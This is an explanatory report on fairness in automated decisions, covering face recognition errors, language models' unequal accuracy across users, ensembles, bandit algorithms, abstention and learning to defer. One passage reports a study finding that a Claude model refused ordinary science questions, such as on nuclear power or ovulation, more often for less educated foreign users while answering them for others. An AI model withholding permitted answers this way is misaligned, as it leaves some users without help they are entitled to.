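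The two errors need different remedies. Missed matches depend heavily on the photograph. They may become more common if the lighting is too dim for dark skin or too bright for fair skin, or if nobody adjusts the camera for a very tall or short person. Better cameras would do little to reduce differences between groups in false match rates, which appear even with excellent photographs because an algorithm may give systematically higher similarity scores to pairs of people from one group.

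The consequences also differ. When NIST published an earlier study of 18.27 million images, it noted that a missed match may mean only that someone has to try again to unlock a phone. A false match in a police search can make an innocent person a suspect. Suppose police search for a man who is not in their database, which holds photographs of 100,000 people from his group. With a false match rate of 3 in 100,000, the search will return three innocent people on average, or thirty if the rate for his group is ten times higher. NIST says that some search software needs separate tests because it doesn't compare pairs one at a time.

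Algorithms have improved a lot. In slides, NIST's Grother describes "broad durable gains", charts one company's missed matches from 2017 to 2026 with false matches held at one in a million, and warns about the continued use of old algorithms. Overall improvement doesn't necessarily make groups more equal, since two groups' error rates can both halve while one remains ten times the other. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that on the related task of estimating age from a photograph, both average errors and demographic disparities are falling among the newest algorithms.

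Unlike the studies of doctors and oximeters, the record on face recognition includes real decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken matches by March 2026. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant, so the people who were supposed to check the match also failed. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and its staff confronted and sometimes banned customers because of mistaken matches. Federal regulators barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. They noted more false positives in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

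These cases show that false matches have harmed people. They are weaker evidence about how much more often this happens to one group than to another, because we can't work out a rate from the number of arrests without knowing how many searches police ran for each group. The Rite Aid comparison is between stores, which may differ in their cameras and staff as well as their customers.

### Language models and their users

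A language model has to infer who its user is from what the user writes. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether this affects the answers by putting a short biography before each multiple-choice question. In one experiment they wrote pairs of biographies that differed in education but had very similar wording and identical hobbies. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 science questions that each model answered correctly:

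| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude was much less accurate for the less educated Iranian, while GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. Llama was less accurate with each of these four biographies than without one, but it did better for the less educated American than for the more educated one, so the biographies may simply have distracted it. On a second set of questions, about common misconceptions, Llama was more accurate with each biography than without one. In other experiments, GPT-4 was also less accurate for less educated users, by a small but significant margin.

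Some of Claude's loss of accuracy came from refusals. Across both sets of questions, it refused to answer 10.9% of questions for less educated foreign users and 3.6% when there was no biography. It declined to tell some of these users about nuclear power or ovulation, although it answered the same questions for others. A test of average accuracy wouldn't reveal that the model was withholding answers it could give.

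The study's main weakness is its artificial biographies. Another language model wrote many of them, and they are close to caricature. One less educated user, for example, lives in a small Russian village and likes fishing, folk music and old cars. Few people introduce themselves this way before asking a science question, although a chatbot that stores past conversations may have similar information about them.

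The newer *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) varies how users write instead of what they say about themselves. The researchers had a model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open-weight models. When one aspect of the request, such as its content or spelling, improved by one level on a four-level scale, the answer typically improved by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. For comparison, making a model ten times larger improved answers by about 0.21 points. Models rarely copied the user's spelling mistakes, but a poorly organized request tended to get a poorly organized answer.

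These effects are modest, and part of them may come from the requests rather than the models, since a badly written request can contain less information. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers. They used a model to grade the answers, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.55 with those of human graders. Neither they nor Poole-Dayan and colleagues studied how the answers affected what real users did.

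For dialect, the previous section described Yang's finding that models as recent as GPT-5.5 reason less accurately in African American English. Tests across whole languages are more extensive. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, had seven AI agents carry out tasks on a simulated phone, such as managing email and a calendar, in English and ten other languages. These are the percentages of tasks that four of the agents completed in at least one of three attempts:

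| Agent | English | Average of ten other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 58.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 53.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 56.6 | 38.2 |

When Claude had only one attempt, its gap grew from 9 points to 14. Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of Claude's gap to the agent's own mistakes, 35% to faulty translations of the tasks, and 10% to the automatic grader. Outside English, the three agents whose behavior the researchers examined spent slightly more of their effort looking things up and slightly less making changes. Still, Claude was the best agent on average both in English and in the other languages, so a user who wanted the most reliable agent would have had little reason to switch.

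The gap in points between English and other languages can be a misleading measure of progress. Among four older Qwen models, it was 8.1 points for the smallest and 12.7 for the largest. The smallest model's gap was smaller because it completed so few tasks even in English. Relative to their English scores, Caciolai and colleagues' figures imply that the largest model did slightly better in other languages, at about 60% of its English score compared with about 55% for the smallest.

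*Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this problem by asking each question ten times in the original language and ten times in others, then estimating what fraction of a model's success carries over to the other languages. A score of 0.9 means that a model that always answers a question correctly in the original language does so about 90% of the time in the others. Across 20 models, the median score rose from 0.90 for older models to 0.97 for newer ones on school mathematics, and from 0.75 to 0.93 on a broad multiple-choice exam. There was no clear improvement in recalling facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. Some of the progress may be illusory, because newer models could have seen the test questions during training.

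*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) tested models' reading comprehension and found that none of them did best in English. The models did worse in languages with little training data, especially those not written in the Latin alphabet.

The largest gaps are in languages with few resources. In *M-GATE* (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 0.92 out of 1 for translation involving Maltese but only 0.62 for Fijian. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), the best adviser changed with the language. GLM-5 scored highest on a sequence of East Asian languages, with 90.4 out of 100. On African and South American languages, Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4, and no other model scored above 43.7. Someone who chose GLM-5 for its East Asian results would therefore get much worse translations of the African and South American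 languages than Gemini 3 Flash could provide.

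## How combining advice passes local weakness on to minority cases

Choosing a translation model by its average score leaves speakers of some languages with poor translations. Any system that follows one adviser for everybody has the same problem, and combining several advisers only partly avoids it.

### The best adviser on average

Suppose two advisers judge whether patients have a disease. Adviser A correctly judges 95% of majority patients and 60% of minority patients. Adviser B correctly judges 85% of majority patients and 90% of minority patients. If a tenth of all patients belong to the minority, A's overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%, and B's is 85.5%. A system that picks the adviser with the best overall record follows A and misjudges 40% of minority patients, whereas B would have misjudged 10%. Following A for the majority and B for the minority would raise overall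 accuracy to 94.5%.

A stays ahead even if the minority is much larger. Let q be the minority's share of patients. Compared with B, A gains 10 percentage points on the majority and loses 30 on the minority, so A wins overall whenever

10(1 − q) > 30q, that is, q < 25%.

A hospital where the minority makes up 30% of patients would choose B instead, and its majority patients would then get the worse adviser.

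### Adding a third adviser and taking a vote

A third adviser, C, now joins A and B. C is as accurate as A in both groups, the three decide by majority vote, and their errors are independent within each group. For a minority patient, A and C are both right 36% of the time. Exactly one of them is right 48% of the time, and B's vote then decides the outcome. B is right in 90% of those cases, so the vote is right for 36% + 0.48 × 90% = 79.2% of minority patients. The same calculation gives 98.3% for the majority.

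If A and C always make the same mistakes, B never has a casting vote, and the result is the same as following A.

| Rule | Majority | Minority | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow A | 95.0% | 60.0% | 91.5% |
| Follow B | 85.0% | 90.0% | 85.5% |
| A for the majority, B for the minority | 95.0% | 90.0% | 94.5% |
| Vote, independent errors | 98.3% | 79.2% | 96.4% |
| Vote, A and C err together | 95.0% | 60.0% | 91.5% |
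| Vote for the majority (independent errors), B for the minority | 98.3% | 90.0% | 97.5% |

If the advisers' errors are independent, the vote is more accurate overall than choosing one adviser per group, and much more accurate for minority patients than A alone. But it still misjudges twice as many minority patients as B would.

A vote's accuracy depends on how often the advisers are wrong about the same patients, as well as on their individual accuracies. With the same three advisers, the vote would be right about every minority patient if no two advisers were ever wrong about the same one. But it would be right about only 55% of them, fewer than any of the three advisers alone, if A and C were both wrong about the same 35% of minority patients, A and B about another 5%, and B and C about another 5%.

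The case for voting usually rests on Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters choose between two options, err independently, and are each right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. *When the crowd gets it wrong* (Orzechowski, Sienkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) examines a model in which some voters judge independently while the rest all copy one shared source. If the independent voters are right 60% of the time, a very large group can outvote a mistaken source only when they make up more than five sixths of it, because 60% of five sixths is one half. With a smaller share of independent voters, a very large group is only as accurate as the source, so adding voters can make decisions worse. The researchers reproduced this decline with groups of small machine-learning models, although they chose their two datasets from more than a dozen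 partly because accuracy varied little on the others.

*Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* explains that Condorcet's theorem also works in reverse, so larger groups do worse if each voter is right less than half the time. Suppose each adviser is right for 80% of majority patients and 40% of minority patients, with independent errors. Going from one adviser to a vote of eleven raises accuracy for the majority to 99% and lowers it for the minority to 25%. If the minority is a tenth of patients, overall accuracy still rises from 76% to 91%.

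In practice, a vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 language models multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. The models that were wrong mostly chose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

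### When averaging models helps a minority group

Developers often train the same kind of network several times and average the results. Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023), in *FAIR-Ensemble*, found that this helped most in the cases where the networks were least accurate. They trained 20 networks to tell blond from dark hair in a dataset of celebrity photographs with very few blond men. Averaging raised overall accuracy from 92% to 94%, and accuracy on the under-represented male group from 9% to 22%. In tests on general image collections, overall accuracy stopped improving after four or five networks, but accuracy on the ten hardest categories kept rising with up to 50 networks.

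Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, reached a less favorable conclusion. They averaged the predictions of ten networks on 15 combinations of task and protected group, using chest X-rays and photographs of faces. Performance improved every time, but gaps between groups sometimes grew. When the task was to tell younger from older people, averaging raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points but widened the gap between men's and women's true positive rates by 1.7 points, because the rate rose for men and stayed the same for women. When the task was to recognize gender, the gap in true positive rates between age groups shrank by 0.7 points.

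The two studies give similar explanations. Averaging changes a decision only if the networks disagree, so the group they disagree about more has more to gain. Ko and colleagues' networks disagreed most about the hardest categories. In an experiment with photographs of clothing, Schweighofer and colleagues deliberately made networks disagree more about one group, and that group gained more from averaging. Since averaging reduces only variance, it should help when errors about a minority come from having few training examples, but do little when every network makes the same errors.

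Schweighofer and colleagues also tried two ways of weighting the ten networks unequally, but neither reliably improved the balance between accuracy and fairness. Setting a separate decision threshold for each group worked better. In the age task, this brought the gap back to that of a typical single network and kept the gain in accuracy.

### Weights learned from past mistakes

A system can also learn from experience how much to trust each adviser. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, by Arora, Hazan and Kale, describes a simple way to do this. Every adviser starts with a weight of 1, and each mistake multiplies that adviser's weight by 1 − ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.1. The system gives the answer whose supporters have the most total weight. After m mistakes, an adviser's weight is (1 − ε)^m, regardless of which patients the mistakes affected.

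In every 100 patients, A makes on average nine fewer mistakes than B on the majority and three more on the minority. There are too few minority patients for B's advantage on them to offset A's lead on the majority. With ε = 0.1, A's weight is typically over 500 times B's after 1,000 patients, so the combined vote follows A whenever the two disagree. Adding C changes little, because by then A can outvote B and C together if it has made just one fewer mistake than C.

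The method comes with a strong guarantee. If the system picks an adviser at random in proportion to the weights, its expected number of mistakes is at most

(1 + ε)m + ln(n)/ε,

where n is the number of advisers and m is the number of mistakes the best one made. With A and B, ε = 0.1 and 85 mistakes by A, this comes to about 100 mistakes in 1,000 patients. The guarantee holds for any sequence of patients, even one chosen by an adversary, but the order of patients can create unfairness of its own. A system that simply followed A would satisfy the guarantee and still misjudge 40% of the minority.

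### Learning when only one outcome is visible

The method above needs to know whether each adviser was right, which partial feedback often doesn't reveal. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, present an algorithm for this situation called EXP4. If there are K treatments, EXP4 picks treatment k with probability

(1 − γ) × (share of the total weight behind treatment k) + γ/K,

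where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much it explores. If the treatment works, EXP4 divides the reward by the probability of having picked that treatment, and increases the weight of every adviser who recommended it. A success with a treatment that had a one-in-ten chance of selection therefore counts ten times over. This makes up for how rarely EXP4 tries the treatment, so its estimates are right on average. Treatments that it didn't choose get no credit.

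Suppose A and B now recommend one of two treatments, with the same accuracies as before and independent errors. Suppose also that A already holds 95% of the weight and γ is 0.1. When the two disagree, EXP4 tries B's treatment with a probability of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 9.5%. Among 100 minority patients, there will be about 36 for whom A is wrong and B is right. EXP4 will try B's treatment on three or four of them. The others will get A's treatment, it will fail, and no adviser's weight will change. (If exactly one of the two treatments must work, a cleverer system could infer that B was right. With more treatments, a failure doesn't reveal which of the others would have worked.)

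A simpler method, which Abels and colleagues used for comparison, treats choosing an adviser like choosing a slot machine. It follows one adviser at a time and updates its estimate of only that adviser, so it learns about B only when it follows B.

More exploration would not solve the problem on its own. It would give EXP4 a better estimate of B's overall accuracy, which really is lower than A's. A system can discover that B is better for the minority only if it keeps separate records for the two groups.

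Auer and colleagues' guarantee also compares EXP4 only with the best single adviser. For T patients, K treatments and N advisers, the expected regret is at most about 2.6√(TK ln N) if γ is well chosen. The theorem requires one adviser who always gives every treatment equal odds, so N is 3 here. The limit is about 390 extra failures in 10,000 patients and 3,900 in a million, which is a smaller share of patients. Following A instead of the better adviser for each group causes 300 extra failures in 10,000 patients and 30,000 in a million.

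### A lower bound for following one adviser everywhere

Abels and colleagues turn this contrast into a general lower bound in their work on expertise trees. Suppose a system follows the same adviser for all T patients, and let p be the share of patients for whom that adviser is the best available. The system loses nothing on those patients. On each of the others, it loses some chance of success, and we can call the smallest such loss Δ. Its regret, compared with following the best adviser in each region, is therefore at least

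Δ(1 − p)T.

For adviser A, p is 90% and Δ is 0.3, so the regret is 0.03T, or 30 extra errors per 1,000 patients, all of them for minority patients. Because the bound is proportional to T, the system makes the same share of avoidable errors in its tenth year as in its first. The bound is largest when expertise is spread evenly. If each of four advisers is best for a quarter of patients, any single adviser is the wrong choice for three quarters of them.

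Abels and colleagues state the bound in terms of 1 − p and treat the loss per patient as a constant. This is enough to show that regret grows in proportion to T, but not to choose between two advisers. If the minority were 30% of patients, A would still be the best adviser for most people, but following A would cause 90 extra errors per 1,000 patients, compared with 70 for B.

### Rules that the bound does not cover

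The bound applies to EXP4 once it has settled on A or B. But EXP4's advisers can be any strategies, including "follow A for the majority and B for the minority". If this strategy is added to the list, EXP4's guarantee covers it too. Adding many such strategies weakens the guarantee only slightly, because it depends on the logarithm of their number. However, somebody has to define the groups, and the system has to observe which group each patient belongs to.

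The bound also does not directly cover fixed votes or weighted averages. With independent errors, the vote of A, B and C was right 96.4% of the time without using the patient's group. Following the best adviser in each group gave the right answer 94.5% of the time, so the vote's regret relative to that strategy is negative.

Better weights can improve a vote only if they differ between groups. Liu and Etesami (2025) note in *Online Mixture of Experts* that for two options and independent errors, the best weight for an adviser with accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The advisers' overall accuracies give weights of 2.4 for A and C and 1.8 for B, so any two outvote the third, just as in a simple vote. Accuracies on minority patients alone give 0.4 for A and C and 2.2 for B, so B outvotes the other two together. Accuracies on majority patients alone give weights that again produce the same result as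 a simple vote. Using each group's own weights gives the 97.5% in the last row of the table.

No fixed weights can match this, because with three advisers (and no ties) every set of weights amounts to either a simple vote or following one adviser. Compared with the best weights for each group, the simple vote makes about 11 extra errors per 1,000 patients, all of them on minority patients. The number of extra errors also grows in proportion to the number of patients, so fixed weights can have the problem that Abels and colleagues' bound describes even when the bound doesn't apply to them.

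In Abels and colleagues' simulations, an algorithm that combined all the advice but ignored regions failed to learn once there was more than one region. The test was harsh because each adviser gave honest advice in some randomly assigned regions and deliberately misleading advice in the others, so an adviser's average record was a poor guide to whom to trust.

Advisers who report well-calibrated confidence can also get around the bound. Suppose A reports 95% confidence for majority patients and 60% for minority patients, while B reports 85% and 90%. A system that always follows the more confident adviser will choose A for the majority and B for the minority without knowing who belongs to which group. But this works only if their confidence is accurate within each group. If A always reports 91.5% and B always reports 85.5%, both are perfectly calibrated on average, but the system follows A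 every time. Abels and colleagues warn that votes weighted by confidence quickly get worse when the confidence is inaccurate.

### Routers that could use context but often don't

A router is software that sends each query to one of several language models. It can examine the query before it chooses, so the lower bound need not apply to it. Even so, *LLMRank* (2025) reports that many routing methods send most queries to the one model that performs best at a given cost. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) finds that when only one or a few models answer correctly, as adviser B does in some cases, current routers often fail to pick them.

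A cruder method can do better. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) describes a test of 14 models on 294 questions. The best single model answered 245 correctly. A fixed table that assigned one model to each type of task answered 262 correctly, at less than half the cost. The lead of 17 questions is modest, since repeating the test changed the score on about 16 questions per model. Counting only answers that were right both times, the best model missed 29 questions that another model answered, and the table improved the result on 21 of them.

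## What happens when a model abstains or defers

A model can abstain, leaving a case to a person when its confidence is below some threshold. A system can also learn to defer, choosing for each case whether the model or a particular adviser should decide. Either method can raise average accuracy while doing little for the group for which the model is least accurate.

### Confidence thresholds and signed margins

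Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, describe each answer by a number called its margin. If the model gives its answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of p, its confidence is

½ ln(p/(1 − p)),

which is 0 when p is 50%, about 0.4 when p is 70%, and 1.1 when p is 90%. The margin equals the confidence if the answer is right, and minus the confidence if it is wrong. A large negative margin is therefore a confident mistake. Here are the margins for 100 invented patients, a tenth of them from a minority:

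| Answer | Margin | Majority patients | Minority patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% sure | +1.1 | 57 | 2 |
| Right, 70% sure | +0.4 | 20 | 4 |
| Wrong, 70% sure | −0.4 | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong, 90% sure | −1.1 | 3 | 3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model abstains on everyone in the two middle rows. Accuracy rises from 83% for all patients to 91% for those remaining, and from 86% to 95% for the majority. For the minority it falls from 60% to 40%, because the model's predictions were right for four of the five minority patients it abstains on and only two of the five remaining.

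Comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy across all patients would not reveal the problem, because answers given with 70% confidence are right 69% of the time and those given with 90% confidence are right 91% of the time.

Suppose a doctor who is right about 90% of patients in both groups takes over the cases on which the model abstains. Together, the model and the doctor are right about 93% of majority patients but only 65% of minority patients. The doctor alone would have been right about 90% of minority patients, but she doesn't see the cases in which the model is confident and wrong.

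### Five datasets with a misleading clue

Jones and colleagues looked for this effect in five datasets where a clue usually, but not always, goes with the right answer. They trained ordinary models and then raised the confidence threshold step by step.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | Accuracy on the worst group as abstentions increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is this celebrity blond? | Gender | Fell |
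| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird? | Background | Rose at some thresholds, fell at others |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung? | Medical device in the X-ray | Rose at some thresholds, fell at others |
| CivilComments | Is this comment toxic? | Mention of Christianity | Rose at some thresholds, fell at others |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | Negation words | Rose slowly |

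Each group is defined by the correct answer and whether the clue is present. In CelebA, the worst group tended to be blond men, who appeared in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. In the X-rays, it tended to be patients who had fluid but no device, which is the same chest-drain shortcut as before.

Abstaining raised average accuracy in all five datasets. On CelebA, however, the more confident the model was about an image from the worst group, the more likely it was to be wrong. On MultiNLI, abstaining on half of all cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

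The researchers repeated the tests with another measure of confidence, Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off. Confidence is high if the answer's probability hardly changes between runs. The pattern was similar, and the results were slightly worse.

These groups are not the same as demographic groups. Most men in CelebA are not blond, and the gender clue helps the model classify them correctly, so accuracy can fall for blond men without falling for men in general. In the X-ray data, Jones and colleagues deliberately strengthened the clue by selecting training images so that the presence of the device matched the diagnosis in 90% of them.

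### Spreading abstentions evenly

Abstention changes everyone's accuracy, so Jones and colleagues compare the model with a neutral baseline. The baseline keeps as many right and wrong answers as the model does at a given threshold, but draws them at random from all the model's right and wrong answers, regardless of group. In the table of invented patients, 59 of the 83 right answers and 6 of the 17 wrong ones remain after abstention. Applying the same proportions to the minority leaves about 4.3 right answers and 1.4 wrong ones, an accuracy of 75% instead of the model's 40%. The majority would have 92% instead of 95%, and overall accuracy would still be 91%.

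Nobody could use this as a method, because it requires knowing in advance which answers are wrong. But it is a fairly undemanding standard, since it only requires the model to abstain on right answers at the same rate in every group, and likewise for wrong answers. The real thresholds still did substantially worse than this standard for the worst-performing groups.

Part of the explanation is that groups start from different accuracies. Suppose each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1:

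| Average margin | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy at a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% |

Confident answers come from the two ends of the curve. If the curve's center is below zero, more of these answers are wrong than right, and the share that are wrong grows as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric curves, raising the threshold always improves a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and always reduces it if it starts below. This matches the result on CelebA, where the worst group started below 50%.

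A second proof covers two groups whose curves have the same shape (again from a broad class) and differ only in their centers. In that case, abstention never does better for the weaker group than an even spread would. If the group in the middle row is a tenth of cases and everyone else is in the top row, an even spread would make that group's accuracy 84% instead of 68%. Neither proof covers every dataset. In Waterbirds and the X-rays, the worst group started with accuracy above 50% but had more confident mistakes than a symmetric curve would produce, and its accuracy fell at some thresholds.

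The remedy tested was to make accuracy more equal across groups before the model abstained on any cases. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples, while group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss. Models trained with group DRO started with much smaller accuracy gaps, and their margins were distributed similarly in every group. Raising the threshold then consistently improved the worst group's accuracy, at about the rate expected if abstentions were spread evenly across groups, although small shortfalls remained in Waterbirds and the X-rays. Group DRO requires group labels for the training examples but not for new cases.

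### Who bears the abstentions

Abstention affects the people who get no answer as well as the accuracy of the answers a model gives. In the invented table, the model abstains on half of the minority patients and a third of the majority patients. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines this burden under UK law.

They conclude from Jones and colleagues' work and later studies that uncertain predictions are often concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstention can widen existing gaps. But this pattern doesn't always hold. Cooper and colleagues' work on retrained models, which they cite as evidence for it, includes a case where the larger group's predictions were less consistent.

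In one hypothetical example from Sargeant and colleagues, a bank uses a model to predict who will repay a loan. Applicants with short or incomplete credit histories get uncertain predictions, so the bank sends them to manual review more often. They wait longer, and the result depends more on which loan officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues did not measure what happened to real applicants.

They compare abstention with an alternative that they call selective friction. The officer always sees the prediction, but a yellow flag appears when the model is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction is

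−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 when p is 50%, about 0.47 when p is 90%, and 0 when the model is certain. For yes-or-no predictions, a limit on entropy picks out the same cases as a confidence threshold. Friction therefore flags the people on whom the model would otherwise abstain. It does not help with confident mistakes because it does not flag them.

A flag can also do harm if an officer treats it as a reason to reject someone the model would have accepted. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang 2023, cited by Sargeant and colleagues) found that most people who overrode an algorithm did so no better than at random or in ways that favored groups already better off. A few people outperformed the algorithm, but they are hard to identify in advance. The experiment on assisted physicians described earlier gives another reason for caution,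 since equally accurate suggestions led to less equal decisions.

Sargeant and colleagues think that neither method is likely to be direct discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, because a model can be uncertain for many reasons and its uncertainty is too loosely tied to race or sex to be a proxy for either. They find indirect discrimination more plausible, because sending a protected group's cases to a slower, less consistent process more often can put that group at a particular disadvantage. Abstention would then be lawful only if it were a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

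To justify abstention, the bank would have to show that abstaining reduces mistakes and that no measure that discriminates less would be enough. Alternatives include correcting the model's confidence within each group, setting a different threshold for each group, and friction. Friction is easier to defend because everyone goes through the same process and the officer still has the information in the prediction. But friction could fail the same test if flags led officers to reject more applicants from a protected group.

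Public bodies have a further duty to look for discrimination. In *Bridges v South Wales Police*, a case about face recognition, the Court of Appeal found that the force had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased, so the claimant didn't have to prove that it was.

Data protection law may have the opposite effect. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the safeguards for fully automated decisions don't apply to decisions with "meaningful human involvement". This gives firms a reason to involve a person, even if that person just approves whatever the model predicts. Sargeant and colleagues recommend that reviewers record why they agreed or disagreed, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether friction leads to better decisions than abstention.

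### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold uses no information about the person who takes over. In the table of invented patients, a better system would send all ten minority patients to the doctor, who is right 90% of the time, and use the model only for majority patients where its confidence is 90%. This would raise accuracy for minority patients from 65% to 90% and leave accuracy for majority patients at 93%.

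Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, give the ideal rule for a model with several advisers, which is to assign each case to whichever of them is most likely to be right about it. If the model has a 70% chance of being right on some case and two doctors have 60% and 85%, the second doctor should decide. If both doctors had a 60% chance, the model should decide, despite its 30% chance of being wrong.

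If the probabilities were exact, this rule would choose the best adviser in every region the system can distinguish. But it still relies on one adviser at a time, so it can do worse than a good combination of advisers, as it would with advisers A, B and C in the previous section.

In practice the system has to estimate the probabilities. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, train one model to predict whether a given adviser will be right about a given case. Its inputs are the case's features and the adviser's identity, and it learns from past cases on which at least one adviser gave a judgment. Many other methods need every adviser's judgment on every training case, which few organizations have. Using one model for all advisers lets data about one improve the estimates for another. That helps when data are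 scarce, but the model may underestimate an adviser who is unusually good at some rare kind of case until it has enough examples.

A separate step then assigns the cases to minimize the expected cost of errors without giving anyone more work than they can handle. In simulated fraud detection with nine artificial analysts, this reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%.

Other methods train the model and the deferral rule together. In Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, the system gives every adviser, including the model itself, a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the case. For a yes-or-no question, let s be the total weight of those who answer yes. The system's probability of yes is

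eˢ/(eˢ + e¹⁻ˢ),

so it answers yes when s is above 0.5. Training minimizes a joint loss,

α₁ × (the model's own loss) + α₂ × (the loss of the combined answer),

where α₁ and α₂ set the importance of each part. Each training step shifts weight toward advisers who were right about the case. Because the combined answer counts, the model can concentrate on cases that nobody else handles well.

Keswani and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 artificial cases in three clusters. A simple model could learn only one cluster. Two advisers were each perfect on a different one of the remaining clusters and guessed on the other cases. The model alone was right 67% of the time, and the jointly trained system was right 100% of the time. A method that gave each adviser a single reliability score also reached only 67%, because neither adviser was reliable on average.

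Specialization becomes a problem when advisers are unavailable. Alves and colleagues point out that joint training makes the model worst at the cases it is most likely to pass to an adviser. If the right doctor is off duty, for example, the model may have to decide those cases itself. They train the model separately for this reason.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for cases where the available advisers change over time and feedback is partial. The method usually takes the available option with the highest score and sometimes tries another at random. Its regret is the number of extra errors it makes compared with the best fixed rule of a simple linear form. Under some technical assumptions, regret over T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that allows 100 extra errors in 1,000 cases (10%) and 10,000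 in a million (1%). However, the best fixed rule may itself perform poorly for a small group.

### Deferring to advisers with biases

Keswani and colleagues tested whether deferral can correct for advisers who do worse on one dialect. The system had to classify about 25,000 Twitter posts as offensive or not. Software had labeled 36% of the posts as African American English (AAE).

The twenty advisers were synthetic. Fifteen were less accurate on AAE posts and five on the others, with accuracies drawn at random between 60% and 100%. Besides the basic joint loss, the researchers tried a version that gives both dialects equal importance and a "minimax" version that minimizes the loss of whichever dialect has the higher one. Neither needs extra dialect labels for new posts. They then repeated the comparison on 1,471 posts with judgments from 170 real crowd workers. The table shows the percentage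 of posts that each system classified correctly:

| System | Synthetic advisers, AAE | Synthetic advisers, other | Crowd workers, AAE | Crowd workers, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 96 | 86 | 80 | 76 |
| Basic joint loss | 97 | 89 | 83 | 87 |
| Equal importance | 98 | 92 | 81 | 87 |
| Minimax | 97 | 98 | 83 | 87 |

With synthetic advisers, the minimax version cut the gap between dialects from 10 points to 1. But the dialect with more errors was the more common one, so this did not test whether the method helps a minority. A simpler method that sent every post to the advisers with the best overall records scored 95% on AAE posts and 97% on the others. Choosing advisers post by post therefore spread the work among more of them but added little accuracy, probably because some of the twenty happened to be good at both dialects.

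The crowd workers' accuracy varied by dialect. Of the 170, 92 were more accurate on posts that were not in AAE, by an average of 8.5 points, and 75 were more accurate on AAE posts, by 7.1 points. Yet the versions designed for fairness gave about the same results as the basic one. All three improved accuracy, by 1 to 3 points on AAE posts and 11 points on the others. Accuracy had been higher on AAE posts and was now lower, though with standard errors of 2 to 5 points, some of this may be chance. A majority vote of the roughly ten workers who judged each post was right about 87% of the time, compared with 84% to 85% for the trained systems.

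Keswani and colleagues suggest that the system had too few past judgments to learn what each worker was good at. Each had labeled only 50 to 100 posts. When the system could consult only some of the workers on each post, it needed about 60 of them to match the model alone.

### Advisers who are rarely the best choice

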